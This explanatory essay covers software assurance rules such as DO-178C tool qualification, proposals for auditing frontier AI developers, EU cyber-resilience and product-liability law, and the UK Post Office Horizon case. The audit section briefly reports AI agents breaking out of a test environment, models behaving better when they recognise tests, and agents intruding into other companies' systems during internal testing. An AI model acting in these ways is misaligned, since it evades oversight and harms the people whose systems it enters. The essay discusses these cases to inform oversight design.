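Aviation has unusually detailed rules about relying on automatic checks. Companies that write software for airliners usually follow the 2011 standard DO-178C. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) recognises it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A company may use another method if it is equally safe and EASA approves it.

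Under DO-178C, the amount of evidence required depends on how severe the effects of a software failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft, and Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. The developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. For 30 of the Level A objectives, the person who checks the work can't be the person who did it. The developer must also link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which helps reviewers find code that no requirement explains.

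A tool can take the place of a human checker. But if the developer uses a tool to skip, shorten or automate a required step, and nobody checks the tool's output, the developer has to *qualify* the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that use. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives its customers the same advice. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence for five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the most demanding:

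| What the tool does | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks something, and the developer uses the result to skip other work too | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks something and could miss a fault | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first row is stricter because a code generator can put a fault into the aircraft, while a checking tool can only fail to detect one. At level 5, the developer mainly has to state what the tool should do in this project and show by testing that it does. At level 1, the developer also needs evidence of how the tool was designed, reviewed and tested. According to Rapita Systems, this testing is nearly as rigorous as the testing of Level A software.

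Qualification covers a particular use. A tool that one company qualified for its braking software may need more evidence before another company can rely on it for an autopilot.

### AI-written code in aircraft

DO-178C has no separate rules for AI-written code. If engineers review and test a model's code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, they don't have to qualify the model, because they have checked its output. But they save much less time this way.

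To skip those checks at Level A, they would have to qualify the model at level 1, and it is hard to see how they could. Engineers can compare a conventional code generator's source code with its requirements, but a language model has nothing comparable for them to read. It may also write different code each time it receives the same request.

ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, raises the same difficulty. The slides question whether anyone can estimate how often such a tool misses faults or raises false alarms, and whether the tool can explain its decisions. They conclude that a human must stay involved until the qualification standard changes. These are the views of engineers who work with the standards, not a regulator's ruling.

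ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard on AI, ED-324, which its developers planned to publish at the end of 2026. ED-324 is mainly about AI that runs inside aviation products, so it may not settle how to treat a model that only writes the code.

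Machine-checked proof may avoid the problem. EASA also recognises a formal-methods supplement to DO-178C that allows proofs to replace some reviews and tests. A company could let an unqualified model write both the program and its proof, then qualify only the proof checker, which should be far easier than qualifying the model. Somebody would still have to show that the specification is right and that the proof applies to the machine code in the aircraft.

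### Auditing a whole AI company

The most capable AI models face nothing as strict as aviation certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still mislead. Staff may be using a more capable version with fewer safeguards, and the company may change a filter or give the public model a new tool the day after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation becomes part of an agent that carries out long tasks. Even well-designed safeguards on the public service don't help if a thief can copy the model and run it without them. An audit confined to ChatGPT, for example,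 would have revealed little about the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
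| 2 | Months | Some access to models' internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year |
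| 4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, inspections of computer hardware and short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for every developer whose models are at most a year behind the best, and level 2 soon for the leaders. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if significant investment began soon. They warn that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

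A company has good reasons to limit auditors' access to its model, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help somebody steal the model. The proposed solution is a secure environment where auditors can test the model but not copy it, and where the company can't watch the tests. Companies in other industries use similar "clean rooms" to examine confidential documents before a merger. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

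Audit results would also expire when the company makes an important change, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require a new audit. At level 2 and above, auditors would confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, which is part of the fourth premise.

The proposal has serious problems, several of which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. There are no generally accepted criteria for judging whether a developer is safe enough. There are few experts, and many own shares in the companies they would audit. The proposal bars lead auditors from holding such shares directly but lets other team members hold them if they disclose it.

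Level 1 might also mislead the public. Auditors at that level take most of the company's statements at face value, and some other professions would not call the result an audit. A headline that a model "passed an independent audit" would probably leave this out. Higher levels reduce the problem, but even full access doesn't help much if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from a market in audits. This is a reason to want evidence from people with no such interest, though not to reject the argument.

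### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. The contract may guarantee the fee whatever the auditor finds, but an auditor who wants the job again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider a guaranteed fee insufficient and call for progress by the end of 2026 on payment systems that don't depend on the audited company.

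They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The usual limit in other fields is 10% or 15% of annual fees. That would be hard to meet with only a handful of leading developers, so they suggest that AI auditors might need a higher one. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the US board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

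An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Polluting factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

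The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the payment system alone. It also depended on a second person being able to repeat the measurement. That is possible for chimney smoke and many software tests, but much harder for the honesty of an AI model.

Software can also blur the line between preparing for an audit and carrying it out. The start-up Delve sells automated help with compliance, including SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data. In 2026, DeepDelver's *Delve*, written anonymously by an employee of one of its customers, accused Delve of faking compliance, citing a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports.

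IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusations. The most serious is that somebody generated the auditors' conclusions before the period under review had ended. Reports also allegedly rated security measures as effective when evidence for them was missing. If the accusations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

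Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue the reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says it supplies standard templates, not ready-made evidence. The allegations remain unproven, but Delve's reply shows how much depends on the auditor. If software gathers the evidence and drafts the documents, a customer who reads the report can't tell whether the auditor tested anything or only signed it.

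### Self-assessment and outside assessment in EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The whole law applies from 11 December 2027 (European Commission, timeline in *Cyber Resilience Act*).

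Whether a manufacturer may assess its own product depends on the type of product. The rules in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, are roughly these:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most products, such as a photo editor | The manufacturer |
| Important products, class I, such as browsers and password managers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
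| Important products, class II, such as firewalls | An outside body |
| Critical products, such as smartcards | An outside body, under an EU certification scheme if the law requires one |

As an exception, manufacturers of open-source products in the two "important" classes may assess them without an outside body if they publish the technical documentation. The xz backdoor is a reason for caution, because the malicious files sat in a public repository for weeks before anyone noticed them.

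For a browser maker, the choice of standard also determines who can do the assessment. The first standard supporting the law was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It contains general principles. More than 30 other standards are in preparation, including detailed ones for particular products. A browser maker with no recognised standard to apply in December 2027 will need an outside assessor.

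There may not be enough assessors. Member states are supposed to have enough by 11 December 2026, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, the rules for appointing assessors took effect before the assessors were in place.

By law, an assessor may not help develop the products it assesses or offer consultancy that compromises its independence. It also may not base its managers' and staff's pay on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results. These rules remove the most direct conflicts of interest, but an assessor may still depend on manufacturers for future business.

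Public authorities have stronger rights to information than customers and can demand the internal documents they need to judge a product's design and how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. Customers mainly see the CE mark, which the manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU rules. An outside body's number appears next to the mark only if that body assessed the manufacturer's whole quality system. Customers often can't tell from the mark alone whether anyone outside the company examined the product.

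### When a government examines the model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, with powers that auditors usually lack. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine companies, including for refusing access. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

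These powers avoid the problem of a company choosing its own examiner, but they may not cover everything a company does before release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption applies to the kind of internal testing in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

The United States has taken a less formal approach. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the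 framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which standard the government applies, or whether it applies the same one to every company.

### Who pays when a certified product fails

The EU has also rewritten its rules on compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies first put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

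Suppose a company sells an app that warns people with diabetes when the largest of their recent blood-sugar readings is too high. An AI system wrote the app, which contains the last-element fault but passed its test on [1, 2, 3]. A user's readings are 6, 15 and 7, so the app uses 7 and gives no warning, and the user becomes ill.

Under the directive, she has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The company that develops the app, or sells it under its own name, counts as the manufacturer. It can't escape liability by pointing out that an AI system wrote the code.

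She may have trouble proving the defect, because the company has the code and the test records. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

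Passing a test or holding a certificate is not by itself a defence. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would fail here, because a second list in a different order would have exposed the fault. It may become harder for companies to use as AI systems get better at finding faults.

Member states must write these rules into national law and may drop that last defence. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by August 2026, and eight others had published bills. Most of the countries it compared were keeping the defence, but Finland's draft left it out.

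The directive protects only individuals, and it covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A company that loses money because certified accounting software gave a wrong total has to rely instead on its contract or on other laws, and software contracts often limit what the supplier must pay. The directive also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

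The directive also does not list certifiers among those who must pay. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer assumes responsibility when it declares that its product complies, even if an outside body assessed the product. That body must normally carry liability insurance, but other laws determine whether it owes anything to an injured user.

A scandal over breast implants shows how hard it can be to settle who answers for a certifier's mistakes. The French company PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had certified its quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, unless it had evidence of a problem. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. In 2021, a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland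 had been negligent, although the company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales assume almost the opposite of the EU directive. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains that these courts presume a computer worked correctly unless someone produces evidence that it didn't.

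The law used to be stricter. Under a 1984 Act, prosecutors could use computer evidence only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. According to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, in 1995, arguing that it would have difficulty prosecuting people unless courts presumed that computer evidence was accurate. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the requirement ended in 2000, according to the Law Gazette.

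The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. In 2019, a court found that Horizon had faults that could create apparent shortfalls. In May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed convictions from the Horizon period.

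The presumption put the burden on subpostmasters, who could see that their accounts didn't balance but had no access to Horizon's code or its records of known faults. Fujitsu, which supplied the system, and the Post Office were in a much better position to investigate.

Another problem with the presumption is that many of a reliable system's alarms can be false. Suppose that each year, Horizon creates a false shortfall at one branch in 1,000, and one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals money. Among 14,000 branches, that makes about 14 false shortfalls and 14 real ones. Horizon is correct for 99.9% of branches, but an accused subpostmaster is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

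The British government opened a call for evidence on the rule, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), in January 2025. Its foreword describes the rule as a presumption that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. The rule was still in force when the House of Lords debated it in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion".

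### Do mandatory audits make products safer?

The case for mandatory outside audits is that a company checking its own work has a reason to stop looking once it gets a good result, and customers usually can't tell which companies stopped too early. If audits are voluntary, careful companies have higher costs than careless rivals that skip them.

The safety record of airlines, which supporters often cite, doesn't show how much certification contributes. Certification has probably helped, but airlines also benefit from backup systems, pilot training and thorough crash investigations. Aviation certification has also gone badly wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation later criticised the US regulator for delegating too much certification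 work to Boeing's employees.

Critics reply that mandatory audits mainly produce paperwork. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has a policy requiring code review, but finding out whether the reviewers understood the code is much harder. AI may make this worse, because in a few minutes a model can write a convincing policy and records of people following it. Audits also cost small companies proportionally more, and they can delay good products if there are too few auditors.

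The evidence supports the critics about badly designed audits. Before the Gujarat experiment, the factories' mandatory audit reports were often false. PIP passed inspections for years while using the wrong silicone. But the Gujarat audits became much more accurate when the factories no longer chose their auditors and a sample of the measurements was repeated. EU rules for medical devices now require surprise inspections.

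Applying the same idea to software would be cheap. An authority could pick a random sample of certified programs, download the versions that customers use, and run both the original tests and some new ones. It could also ask for records of when the auditor ran each test. These checks would make it much riskier for auditors to write their conclusions before doing the tests, though they wouldn't show whether the standard was a good one.
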